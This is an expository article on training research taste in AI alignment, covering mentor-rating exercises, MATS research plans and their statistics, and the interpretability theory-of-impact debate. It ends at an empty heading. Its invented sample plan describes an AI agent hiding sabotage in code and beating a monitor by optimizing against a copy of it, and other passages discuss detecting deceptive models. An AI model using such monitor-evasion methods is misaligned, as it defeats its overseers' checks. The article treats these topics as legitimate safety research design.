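# Writing research proposals and critiquing other people's work as training for research taste in AI alignment

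## Research taste and why people practise it on paper

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions, approaches and findings are worth pursuing. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, have far more ideas than they can try, and trying one properly takes months. Fellowships, prizes and review schemes therefore have people practise on paper by writing research proposals, explaining how the work would reduce a risk, and criticising what others have written. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, also includes research taste in its standardised assessments for applicants to its empirical track.

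### What taste consists of

Definitions of research taste differ mainly in breadth. The Alignment Forum's one-line entry *Research Taste* equates it with the intuition that leads people to productive lines of inquiry. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) defines it as the ability to judge which untested ideas are worth pursuing, and disputes the old view that this ability is irreducibly individual. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, distinguishes taste in choosing a problem and an approach from the technique needed to carry out the work.

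Neel Nanda, who leads a team in the same area at Google DeepMind and mentors fellows at MATS, defines taste more broadly. He thinks researchers use it throughout a project, whenever they face an open-ended decision and have no obvious way to look up the answer, such as whether to spend a week on an odd result or whether an experiment will convince anyone. He divides taste into intuition, the quick feeling that an idea is promising or a rabbit hole, and some more explicit ingredients. One is a conceptual framework, meaning enough knowledge of the subject to explain why the feeling might be right. Another is a strategic picture of which problems matter and what others have already tried. He also includes conviction, which keeps people going through setbacks, but warns that they usually develop it well before they have the judgment to justify it.

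A learner can read about what others have tried and discuss strategy with colleagues. But intuition, on Nanda's account, grows from seeing many cases and how they turned out, and a young researcher has seen few.

### Why it is slow to learn

Nanda sorts research skills by how long a person waits for feedback. Someone debugging an experiment finds out within minutes or hours whether a fix worked. Feedback takes weeks for the skill of spotting a bad idea without first doing the project, and months for the skill of coming up with good ideas.

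A project's outcome, when it does come, is a poor guide to whether the project was a good choice, because luck and execution also affect it. Suppose one researcher picks projects that succeed 40% of the time, another picks projects that succeed 20% of the time, and each finishes four in a year. The second researcher will have at least as many successes as the first about 40% of the time, so neither can learn much about their taste from that year alone.

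Judging a research direction can take years. In *Two rules for good research taste*, machine learning researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso recalls spending years mastering Bayesian machine learning, a family of methods with strong theoretical arguments behind it, and understanding only at the end why he thought it would never work. He now distrusts any direction that requires a lot of mathematics and has promise but no results. He also doubts that anyone can pass taste on effectively without direct experience.

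Psychologists who study expertise would expect research taste to be hard to learn. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate. Feedback in research is far from immediate, but there is evidence that results are partly predictable. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published ideas, labelled by which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The trained model then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 51% without the training. Written descriptions of ideas therefore carry some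 information about results, at least when "better" means a higher benchmark score.

Alignment adds another difficulty because much of the work concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) makes this point when explaining why research proposals had to be scored by human judgment. A method can work as planned without reducing the danger that motivated it.

### More feedback, of a worse kind

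Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), which he marks as a rough note, starts from the problem that testing a research idea can take months, so a researcher gets feedback on only a few ideas a year. His exercises use faster sources of feedback, such as a mentor's opinion. That opinion is weaker evidence than trying the idea, but a mentor can rate more ideas in an hour than the learner could test in several years.

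He told 80,000 Hours that his simplest exercise is probably the most useful. The learner writes down a list of research ideas, has a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses with the mentor the ones they still disagree about after reflection. His second exercise is to watch for other people trying an idea the learner once had, and to compare their results with what the learner expected. The other three, which give no feedback on particular ideas, are to interview researchers about how they choose problems, to read the history of science to see why some people worked on what their contemporaries ignored, and to list the ways the learner's own community has had wrong taste.

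Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the kind of errors in the easily obtained feedback. If a mentor's scores are sometimes a little high and sometimes a little low, the errors average out over many ratings and do no lasting harm. But if a mentor consistently undervalues theory, more ratings will only reinforce the same mistake in the learner.

Olah also thinks this approach has limits, because nobody has taste without hands-on experience. He says people who look for the perfect problem before doing any research tend to get stuck, and he suggests they help on someone else's project. Nanda likewise tells beginners to take their first projects from a mentor or a published paper, and to worry about taste later.

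### Five ideas and a mentor's scores

Here is the rating exercise with an invented list of ideas. The learner scored them privately before seeing the mentor's scores. Nanda recommends this step because it makes each rating a prediction that can be wrong.

| Idea | Learner | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| A. Train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect lies, and test it on unfamiliar topics | 7 | 8 |
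| B. Repeat a survey of machine learning researchers' views on AI risk | 4 | 3 |
| C. Work out completely how a tiny network does clock arithmetic | 9 | 2 |
| D. Test whether an AI monitor still catches sabotaged code when the saboteur knows how the monitor works | 5 | 7 |
| E. Define honesty formally and prove that a training method produces it | 8 | 5 |

Idea C is the place to start the conversation. Suppose the mentor explains that others have already reverse-engineered such networks, and that the findings applied poorly to large models. The learner can check the first claim in an afternoon. The second is a judgment, but a fairly common one. Nanda, for example, did this kind of work himself and no longer recommends it. There may also be a pattern in the scores, since the learner's two favourites are the tidy mathematical ideas, and the mentor rated both lower than the learner did and the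 messier D higher. This looks like the weakness Garriga-Alonso describes in his younger self, but two ideas are little evidence for it. Comparing scores on the next twenty ideas would settle the question better than thinking more about these five.

The learner cannot infer that C would have failed, and the gap between an 8 and a 7 is meaningless. A single number also combines several judgments: how much the problem matters, how likely the method is to work, whether someone has already done the work, and whether this learner could do it. The 5 for E might mean "important but hopeless" or "feasible and dull", which call for opposite responses.

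A subtler problem is that when the learner drops E because of its low score, usually nobody finds out whether the mentor was wrong about it. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher whom Olah quotes, says that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees much truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since we hear less from people who ignored advice and failed. Waiting for someone else to try E helps only partly, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures and the learner will mostly hear about the rejected ideas that worked. In the interview, Olah also suggested running the experiment when you disagree. Doing that occasionally with a low-scoring idea takes a lot of work, but it tests the mentor's judgment as well as the learner's.

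### Four kinds of practice

Learners who list one-line ideas leave out most of their reasoning. The exercises that alignment programmes use have them write down more of it, and different exercises train different skills.

A research proposal is a short document that sets out, before the work starts, what the researcher will study, how, and why it matters. Preetum Nakkiran, another researcher quoted in Olah's note, recommends writing a few pages before committing more than a month to any project, then getting feedback on them. In Nakkiran's view, the pages should explain why the question is interesting and who would benefit from an answer, and should predict the result, with some early evidence. The writer practises choosing what to study, and also practises predicting, because a written prediction can later turn out wrong. Fellows at MATS write a research plan of this kind.

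A theory of impact, which MATS and many funders call a theory of change, is a written chain of steps by which a project is supposed to reduce a risk. For idea A, the steps might be that the classifier detects lies on unfamiliar topics, developers apply it to new models before release, it flags a model that is deceiving them, and they hold the model back. The chain rests on a threat model, which describes how an AI system could cause serious harm, in this case by deceiving its developers. Writing a theory of impact trains the strategic ingredient in Nanda's account of research taste. The writer may notice that all the planned experiments test the first step, although the doubtful step is the last, because a developer under commercial pressure might not act on the warning.

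Reviewing a finished paper means assessing its merits as well as its faults. The results are in, so the reviewer practises judging whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the finding was worth the effort. This is quite different from choosing a project, which happens before the results are known. Nanda's way to narrow the gap is to stop after the introduction and predict the methods and main results before reading on.

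A critique is narrower than a review because it argues that a proposal, paper or position has a particular fault. When two people exchange critiques, each has to find the step that the other's work most depends on and explain why it fails. The person receiving a critique practises deciding whether to repair the idea, defend it or drop it. Researchers have run experiments on what people learn from each role.

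### Three questions to ask of any exercise

We can ask whether an exercise's scores track anything that matters, whether judges agree with one another, and whether the practice transfers, meaning it improves performance on a different task, such as choosing better projects after a season of reviewing. An exercise can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

Two statistics largely answer the first question. One is rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings of the same items match, with 0 for no relation. The usual version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. In the invented example, the learner's order is C, E, A, D, B and the mentor's is A, D, E, B, C. The squared differences add up to 26, which gives −0.3. This apparent disagreement could easily be chance, because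 with only five items, 82 of the 120 possible orderings give a value at least as far from zero.

Reviewers' scores for a research idea can be a weak guide to how the finished project turns out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea that expert reviewers had already scored, spending 103 hours on average. New reviewers then scored the results. The rank correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.12 for the 19 ideas that came from people and −0.09 for the 24 written by an AI model. Reviewers of the bare ideas had often assumed that the method would work, and reviewers noticed missing comparisons or high costs only when they saw the finished projects. The samples are small, and a correlation of 0.12 from 19 ideas is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.5. But the correlation matters for Olah's trade, because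 the quality of the proxy limits what a learner can gain from it. If a mentor's scores correlate at 0.5 with how ideas turn out, and the learner comes to match the mentor at 0.8 but learns nothing about outcomes from other sources, the learner's own correlation with outcomes will be about 0.4.

When the outcome is either success or failure, AUC is more convenient. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If other groups carried out all five ideas and only A and E succeeded, there would be six pairs of one success and one failure. The mentor scored the success higher in five of those pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83, and the learner did so in four, which gives 0.67. If D had succeeded instead of E, the learner's AUC would have been 0.33 and the mentor's 1. With so few projects, a single outcome can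 change the AUC this much. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, which covered 393 applicants, the test had an AUC of 0.63 for predicting which applicants mentors would rank.

That last outcome is a judgment by mentors, and the choice of measure is often the weakest part of such studies. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) object to using citations, which arrive years late and partly reflect how well known a paper's authors are. They instead compared choices with the next step that a paper's own authors had recommended, without treating it as the correct answer. In a small pilot, people picked that step over a plausible alternative in 58 of 95 choices (61%).

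Inter-rater agreement, which answers the second question, is how often two people reach the same verdict when they judge the same items independently. Suppose the first mentor would pursue A and D, and a second mentor would pursue A and E. They agree on A, B and C, which is three of the five ideas, or 60%. That is only 8 percentage points above chance, because two mentors who each picked two ideas at random would agree on 52% of them on average. Real figures can be just as modest. When Baig and colleagues asked safety researchers to compare proposals, agreement began at 53% and reached 68% only after discussion and only for confident judgments.

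Specialists who agree can also be wrong. Wen and colleagues had groups of five specialists vote on 45 of the study's pairs of ideas. Individual votes matched the group's majority 75% of the time, but the majority picked the better idea in only 49% of pairs. The 75% also overstates how much they agreed, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time.

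Transfer is the hardest of the three to establish, and there is no ready statistic for it. A fellow whose tenth proposal scores higher than the first may have better taste, or may only have learnt the rubric, the list of criteria and points that the graders use. To tell these apart, someone has to give a different task, such as choosing between projects whose results are known but hidden, both to people who did the exercise and to similar people who spent the same hours on something else.

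## The research plan written by fellows at MATS

Fellows at MATS write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. MATS has kept these scores, along with mentors' evaluations of the same fellows and records of their later publications, so researchers can check how well the scores predict either. It is harder to tell whether fellows learn anything from writing the plan.

### The assignment

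MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) contains the instructions for the summer 2024 cohort. Fellows had to submit about two to five pages, which staff expected to take 5 to 8 hours. The plan starts with a description of at most 120 characters and an abstract of at most 1,000. The fellow then describes a threat model, gives a theory of impact with the main ways the project might fail, and explains why they chose this project. Next, they outline the experiments and outputs and, more briefly, what they would do afterward if the work succeeded. Teams can submit a joint plan.

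MATS designed the plan to resemble an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that has paid for many fellows to continue their projects after the main programme. MATS wanted fellows to examine their projects critically and also to learn to present them to appeal to funders. These aims can conflict, because a fellow who realises halfway through that the project probably won't matter has little reason to say so in a document that will become a grant application. The scoring partly counteracts this by awarding points to fellows for stating their doubts.

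The plan also comes later than a proposal normally would. According to MATS, fellows have traditionally submitted it midway through the programme, and the 2024 instructions describe it as mainly about work the fellow has done and will continue. So fellows are often defending a choice they made weeks earlier, with some early results to support it.

Graders give up to 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of impact, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs. For the threat model, they check whether the fellow explains how much the project could reduce the risk, how feasible that is, and how neglected the approach is. For the theory of impact, they consider whether the mechanism is plausible and whether the fellow has named its key assumptions and the ways it could go wrong, including misuse of the results. They also give credit for reasoning that an outsider can follow and check.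 The activities should be specific, measurable and achievable in the time available. Graders also look for a timeline and some idea of how it would change if an experiment failed.

### A short plan and its score

Here is an invented plan, much shorter than a real one, for a project on AI monitors that check code for sabotage.

> AI companies let AI agents write much of their code. The threat model is that an agent with aims of its own could hide sabotage in that code, for instance by weakening a safety check. Companies can have a second AI model, the monitor, read every change and flag suspicious ones, but an agent that knows how the monitor works may get past it. This project will measure how much that knowledge helps the agent. The theory of impact is that companies will use the results to choose better monitors, which will reduce the risk. In the experiment, a model will write honest and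 sabotaged solutions to 200 programming tasks, both with and without having read the monitor's instructions. The main result will be the share of sabotaged solutions that the monitor catches. A paper will be ready by the end of the programme.

A grader might score it like this. MATS fixes only the maximum for each part, so another grader could reasonably arrive at different numbers.

| Part | Score | Where the plan loses points |
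|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 13 of 20 | Nothing on who else is studying the problem |
| Theory of impact | 17 of 40 | A jump from a measurement to safer companies; no assumptions, no ways to fail, nothing on misuse |
| Activities and outputs | 28 of 40 | No interim dates, no fallback, no count of false alarms |
| Total | 58 of 100 | |

The most useful addition to the plan would be its assumption that a model asked to write sabotage is about as good at it as a model with its own reasons. The second model might be much better. Writing this down makes it clear that the experiment is more informative if the monitor fails. If it misses sabotage from a fairly weak saboteur, companies have a problem whatever stronger ones can do. But they would learn little about the saboteurs they are worried about if the monitor caught everything. The writer could make the saboteur stronger, for example by letting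 it try each task 50 times against a copy of the monitor and keep the attempt that the copy rated least suspicious.

The experiment itself is flawed because it doesn't count false alarms. A monitor can catch all the sabotage by flagging every code change. Suppose a company makes 5,000 honest changes a day. A monitor that flags 1% of them gives staff 50 false alarms to read, but one that flags 20% gives them 1,000, and they will soon stop reading. The writer should set a false alarm rate and measure how much sabotage the monitor catches at that rate. A fellow might notice the flaw only when a grader, or a colleague with the rubric, asks how anyone could judge whether the project had succeeded.

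The writer can recover other points with less thought by searching for earlier work, saying which sabotage techniques to withhold from the paper, and setting a date for switching to easier tasks if the model refuses to write sabotage at all. With these changes, the plan might score 85.

But some of those 27 points would come from disclosure. Many of the rubric's questions are about whether the fellow explains or indicates something, so a fellow who lists six serious weaknesses can score better on them than one whose project has only two but who leaves them out. That is a sensible way to teach candour, but it also lets a careful description of a mediocre project score highly. The instructions require fellows to justify choosing their project, which is the part closest to research taste, yet the rubric has no separate line for this, and it has no question about a predicted result, such as "the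 catch rate will fall from 90% to 60%".

### When the feedback comes

MATS told the summer 2024 fellows to expect feedback on the plan by the end of the programme, which for most of them would be after the experiments. A grader's warning that the monitor study doesn't account for false alarms is much more useful before the fellow has run 200 tasks than after, although a late warning could still help with the paper, the grant application or the next project.

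MATS also encouraged fellows to get earlier comments by consulting their mentor and its research managers (staff who help fellows plan and keep projects moving) and by sharing drafts in a Slack channel. It linked to four plans from past cohorts as well. A fellow who used all of this would probably learn more from the drafts than from the final score, but the published scores don't show which fellows did.

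MATS promised faster feedback on its other graded assignment, a short talk. In *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023), staff told speakers they would get their evaluations within a week. The rubric for talks also described five levels of performance, from poor to amazing, while the 2024 rubric for plans only lists questions. Fellows who presented in person had to watch and score at least two other talks, which gave them practice in judging. In 2024, fellows did not have to score one another's plans.

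### Grades and self-ratings in winter 2023–24

MATS published detailed results for its winter 2023–24 cohort of 63 fellows. Former fellows graded the plans using a rubric with the same three parts. The median scores were 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other two parts, and the median total was 76. MATS concluded that most fellows could formulate and present a research plan effectively.

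The median is weak support for that, because only the rubric defines what a 76 means. MATS did not report how often two graders agreed on a plan, and it had no scores for plans the same fellows wrote at the start. Baig and colleagues found poor agreement on research proposals even among experienced safety researchers. The grades therefore show what former fellows thought of these plans, but they cannot show whether the writers improved.

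MATS measured improvement by having fellows rate themselves at the start and end of the programme. On a ten-point scale, their ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points for research taste and 1.25 for theory of impact. The taste rating covered how well they could independently revise a research direction. A 5 meant that a fellow could tell when they were stuck but might not find a better direction, and an 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone. The average gain in taste was a little under half the gap between these two levels.

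These were the smallest gains of the four that MATS measured. Fellows reported an increase of 1.93 in their knowledge of the field and 1.53 in technical skill. Knowledge plausibly grows faster than judgment in ten weeks, but self-ratings are weak evidence of this. Fellows who have just finished a demanding programme may want to believe that it worked. They may also rate themselves more strictly as they learn what good judgment involves, which would hide real progress. MATS suggested something similar to explain why some ratings fell. There was no comparison group, and the fellows also spent those weeks working with mentors, doing research and attending seminars, so nobody can tell how much of the 1.35-point gain came from writing the research plan, which takes 5 to 8 hours.

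The evidence that the plan taught grant writing is stronger. At the start, 69% of fellows felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. MATS credited the redesigned research plan along with workshops on theories of impact and grant applications. Of the 42 fellows who then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, 30 received funding. The fund's decisions are an outside judgment, but there is again no comparison group, and fellows had just practised writing this kind of document. The funding results are also weak evidence about whether fellows would choose better projects.

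In that cohort, the quality of the plan was one of three criteria for an extension, a further period of funded research. The other two were the mentor's endorsement and independent funding. MATS accepted 72% of the 50 fellows who applied. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS (2026) said it would decide on extensions by mentor endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellows' assignments.

### Who analysed the scores

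The main evidence comes from a set of 31 analyses on a separate website, dated 10 May 2026, which names no author or publisher. MATS or someone working for it almost certainly produced them. The overview, MATS (2026), draws on applications, mentor evaluations and plan reviews that outsiders could not get, and makes recommendations for choosing the autumn 2026 cohort. The title of another page, MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, refers to the programme's selection score as "our composite". Notes on software bugs and a "project memory" suggest that an AI assistant may have done some of the work.

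MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reads as a working document, and its summaries do not always match its tables, which are safer to rely on. For instance, it states that information from applications explained less than 25% of the variation in mentors' evaluations, but the table above that statement gives 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts.

### What the scores predict

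The abbreviations in the title of MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* stand for "Scholar Research Plan" and "Final Research Plan", the plan's earlier and later names. MATS compared each fellow's score with the average of the mentor's ratings, and separately with publications after the programme. It calculated rank correlations within each of the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, but gave no margins of error. The table adds a 95% confidence interval for each correlation with mentors' evaluations.

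| Cohort | Fellows | Correlation with mentors' evaluations | 95% interval | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 72 | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Eighth | 98 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Ninth | 86 | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 | 0.04 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation that converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n people. For the seventh cohort, z is 0.234 and the standard error is 0.120. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives the interval from 0.00 to 0.44. In another analysis, MATS calculated an interval for a similarly weak correlation among 87 applicants by resampling its data instead, and the interval was about as wide.

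MATS described the correlations as decreasing. The three measured values do decrease, but the true correlation may not have fallen. The gap in z between the seventh and ninth cohorts is 0.174, with a standard error of 0.163. If the true correlation had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Three cohorts with equal true correlations would also give measured values in descending order about one time in six. The true correlation may have fallen, even steeply, but these cohorts are too small to show it.

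Combining the three cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from roughly 0 to 0.25. If you picked two fellows at random, the one with the higher plan score would also have the higher mentor evaluation about 54% of the time. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than these intervals suggest because team members can share a plan, so 86 fellows may have written fewer than 86 plans.

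The change of rubric is another reason to be careful about the trend. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average plan scores of 78.3 in the seventh cohort, 79.8 in the eighth and 2.8 in the ninth. The drop reflects a move to a new rubric, which MATS called the most ambitious in scope. Rank correlations can handle a change of scale, but they cannot correct for a change in what the graders were rewarding.

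### Why the correlations might be low

The correlation would probably be higher in a less selective group. MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, and about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026, so most people who would have written very poor plans never got in. Mentors' evaluations also cover a narrow range. In the ninth cohort, the middle half of fellows had averages between 6.75 and 8.25 out of 10, so small differences in how strict mentors are can easily change how fellows rank.

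Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relationship is linear, the correlation among all applicants is (r/u)/√(1 − r² + r²/u²), where r is the correlation among the people selected and u is the spread of their plan scores divided by the spread among all applicants. Nobody knows u for MATS, because rejected applicants do not write these plans. If u were 0.5, a correlation of 0.13 among fellows would correspond to a still modest 0.25 among applicants. The corrected figure also would not help MATS decide which fellows should get an extension, because that decision is only among fellows.

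The mentors' evaluations also have problems. Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission, but these four ratings tend to rise and fall together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation. That combination would capture about 25% if the ratings were unrelated, but it captured between 60% and 69% in the four cohorts that MATS examined. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings.

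MATS attributed this to a halo effect, meaning that a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every rating. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if fellows who run good experiments also tend to know more about AI safety. A second mentor's independent ratings would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, a plan score that measured one ability would have to be compared with something close to an overall impression.

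None of these four ratings is for research taste. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors to rate taste and theory of impact separately (the averages were 7.2 and 7.0), but the later analysis used the four ratings above. A fellow who is good at deciding what is worth studying but slow at running experiments might write an excellent plan and receive a middling evaluation. MATS considered the similar possibility that the newest rubric captures a project's potential to reduce risk while mentors mostly value execution. If so, both measures could be useful despite the low correlation.

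MATS told the summer 2024 fellows to assume that their mentor would read the plan and take it into account. If later mentors did the same, their evaluations were partly a response to the plan, which should have raised the correlation with the graders' scores. A correlation near zero is therefore more surprising, and it suggests that mentors either gave the plan little weight or judged it differently from the graders.

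Publications are a more independent outcome, but it was too early to measure them for the ninth cohort, whose fellows had had about six months to publish. Only 12 of 87 had published anything. With so few, even a score that ranked all 12 above everyone else would produce a rank correlation of only about 0.60. The observed 0.04 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.53, barely better than guessing. The correlations were also near zero in the two earlier cohorts (0.08 and −0.03), which had more time to publish. Publishing also depends on the mentor, the project and what the fellow does next.

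Other information about fellows also predicts their evaluations poorly. A coding test used to select applicants for MATS had a correlation of about zero with mentors' later ratings. Combining several facts from the applications appeared to work better, explaining at best 34% of the variation in evaluations, for the eighth cohort. But MATS fitted at least six facts to only 67 people, and six random numbers per person would explain about 9% of the variation in a group that size.

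### Whether writing the plan teaches anything

Fellows could learn a lot from writing the plan even if its score predicts little. If every fellow's judgment improved by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same and so would the correlation.

Successful teaching could even lower the correlation. For example, the writer of the monitor study might get 58 points, realise from the exercise that her experiment could only give reassuring results about weak saboteurs, and redesign it. If the redesign impressed her mentor, she would end with a low plan score and a high rating, which would lower the correlation because the exercise worked. A strong correlation would not prove much about teaching either, since fellows who arrived with good judgment might do well on both measures without learning anything.

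MATS reached a similar view in its analysis. It advised against using plan scores as a substitute for mentors' evaluations, but recommended keeping the plan as a "forcing function", a task that makes people do something they would otherwise put off. The plan also gives fellows a document they can use. This case is reasonable, because someone in the middle of a ten-week project can easily spend every day on the next experiment, and it is worth spending 5 to 8 hours to find out that nobody could act on the result. But it rests on the exercise being plausible, because MATS has not tested whether fellows who write plans make better decisions than those who don't.

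Such a test would be fairly easy to run. MATS could randomly assign half of a 120-person cohort to write the plan in week 3 and the other half in week 7, so every fellow would still do the exercise. In week 5, everyone would choose between pairs of past projects whose results were hidden. With 60 fellows in each group, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. That would be a large effect for one short document, so a null result would not rule out smaller benefits, and MATS would probably need to repeat the test over several cohorts to detect them.

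### Who chooses the project

What a fellow can learn from a plan depends heavily on who came up with the project. Judging by the descriptions MATS published for summer 2026, mentors differ widely on this. In a group building cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. One mentor who works on controlling untrusted AI systems offers several projects by default but lets fellows pitch their own. In a more theoretical group, the mentor discusses his research and the fellows' interests with them, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week.

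The "megastream", a large group of mentors who share an application process, starts with a pitch session. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations present projects they would like to see done. Fellows have about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences. From the second week, they work on the project they are assigned. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas.

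The separate four-month Anthropic Fellows Program works similarly. According to Anthropic, its researchers pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. The company wants each project to fit its research priorities and lead to a public output such as a paper. It reports that more than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. That is a good sign for the projects, and it fits Olah and Nanda's advice that beginners should borrow their first problem. But it is weak evidence about the fellows' own taste, because experienced researchers had already thrown out the bad ideas.

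Choosing from a list of pitches still exercises judgment, and in one respect it is better practice than writing a proposal from scratch. The fellow can compare many ideas in a few days, question the people who proposed them, and run a quick experiment on the most promising. But the fellow doesn't get to have a bad idea and find out why it is bad. The list also makes good ideas seem more common than they are. A fellow who has only chosen between projects that senior researchers wanted done may struggle later, when choosing mostly among their own ideas.

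When a mentor has assigned the project, the fellow writes the theory of impact too late for it to inform the choice of project, and is under some pressure to justify work that will happen anyway. Graders cannot easily tell whether the fellow worked out a convincing theory of impact or heard it from the mentor in the first week, which may be another reason why plan scores are such weak evidence about individual fellows. The exercise can still change what the fellow does. Someone assigned to the monitor study cannot switch topics, but they can test a stronger saboteur, or ask a company which false alarm rate it would tolerate before they spend a month on the wrong one.

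## Theories of impact for interpretability and the arguments against them

MATS scores its fellows' theories of impact privately, so outsiders rarely see how a critic attacks one or learn whether the critic was right. Outsiders can see both in a public exchange about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The exchange began in 2022 with a list of reasons to do this research, and a long critique followed in 2023. By December 2026, there was enough evidence to check some of the arguments.

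### A list written in an afternoon

While working at Anthropic, Nanda compiled *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which contains about twenty arguments he had heard for how understanding a model's internals might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some are about checking a model before release, and others are about convincing sceptics that a danger is real. In one, he simply asks how understanding these systems could fail to help. Most entries are a sentence or two long, and he wrote the list in one to three hours.

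He suggested rating each entry out of 10 as a quick exercise. A small discussion group did so, and their favourite was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why models misbehave. They ranked "auditing for deception" second and "better prediction of future systems" seventh out of 19.

### Two entries written out as steps

Each step in a theory of impact rests on an assumption, often about what other people will do with the result. The writer should be able to say what would show that assumption to be false. Nanda's short entries leave out most of the steps, so the chains below add steps he did not write.

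In the entry on prediction, he hopes researchers will find principles of how models work and how they change with scale, rather like scientific laws. His example is induction heads, small parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mary Jones" has appeared once in a text, they help the model expect "Jones" the next time it reads "Mary". Models acquire this ability quite suddenly during training. The chain might go like this:

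1. Researchers work out how a mechanism forms in models they can study now.
2. The same mechanism, or the rule behind it, holds in much larger models.
3. Researchers use it to forecast a new ability or danger, and do better than they could by extending a graph of test scores.
4. Developers believe the forecast and prepare, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying training.

The comparison with test scores is easy to leave out. But if developers would have gotten the same warning from a graph of those scores, the interpretability work didn't reduce the risk any further.

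Nanda thought detecting deception would take much less understanding than fully auditing a model. He saw it as a theory of impact in case interpretability turns out harder than he hoped.

| Step | Assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A deceptive model's internal activity looks different during the audit | The model is computing something related to deception at that moment | A model betrays its developers later but showed no sign beforehand |
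| Auditors recognise the difference | They can tell a plan to deceive from knowledge about deception | The alarm also goes off when the model reads a spy novel |
| They find deception they would otherwise miss | Questioning the model and reading its written reasoning are not enough | Cheaper tests find the same cases |
| The developer repairs the model or holds it back | The developer trusts the warning and can afford to act | The developer trains the model until the alarm goes quiet |
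| Fewer deceptive models come into use | Competitors don't release an equally dangerous model | A rival releases one a month later |

Someone who gives each of these five steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only 17%. That chance may still be enough to justify a career in interpretability, and there are other ways the work could have an impact. Nanda later commented that it is better to have many theories in mind than to reason backwards from one fragile theory.

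But the routes share steps. If twenty routes each have an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 88%. If they all depend on one step that has a 50% chance of succeeding, such as understanding large models well enough, and each then has an independent 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 49%. Adding more routes that depend on the same step cannot raise it above 50%. A critic should therefore look for the steps that many theories share.

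### Objections to the prediction theory

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) answered Nanda's list at length. Segerie helped run AI safety bootcamps and felt he had steered too many people into interpretability. He also looked for shared steps. For example, he accepted the discussion group's favourite theory only if the other theories worked, and he thought almost none of them did.

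Segerie's main objection to the prediction theory was that simpler methods are enough. In Nanda's own example, he argued, researchers had found the sudden change by measuring the model's errors during training and testing whether it could copy random sequences, and looking inside the model showed only that induction heads appeared at the same time. Researchers had also discovered grokking, where a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly learns the general rule, before anyone explained it by looking inside the network. Segerie asked for counterexamples and suggested that anyone who wants to know what future systems will look like should read the latest conference papers.

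One commenter replied that the theory is about what researchers could do once they can reverse-engineer a model like GPT-4, and that nobody expects today's tools to predict the future. This is a fair reading of Nanda, who wrote only that interpretability "may" help, but it makes the theory much harder to test.

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to this style of reasoning. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie replied that this argument proves too much. His position is stronger, at least for someone choosing a project, because the same defence could be made for every unexplored science. Ngo also argued more specifically that interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but another commenter thought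 mathematical theories of deep learning were a more direct route. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

### Objections to auditing for deception

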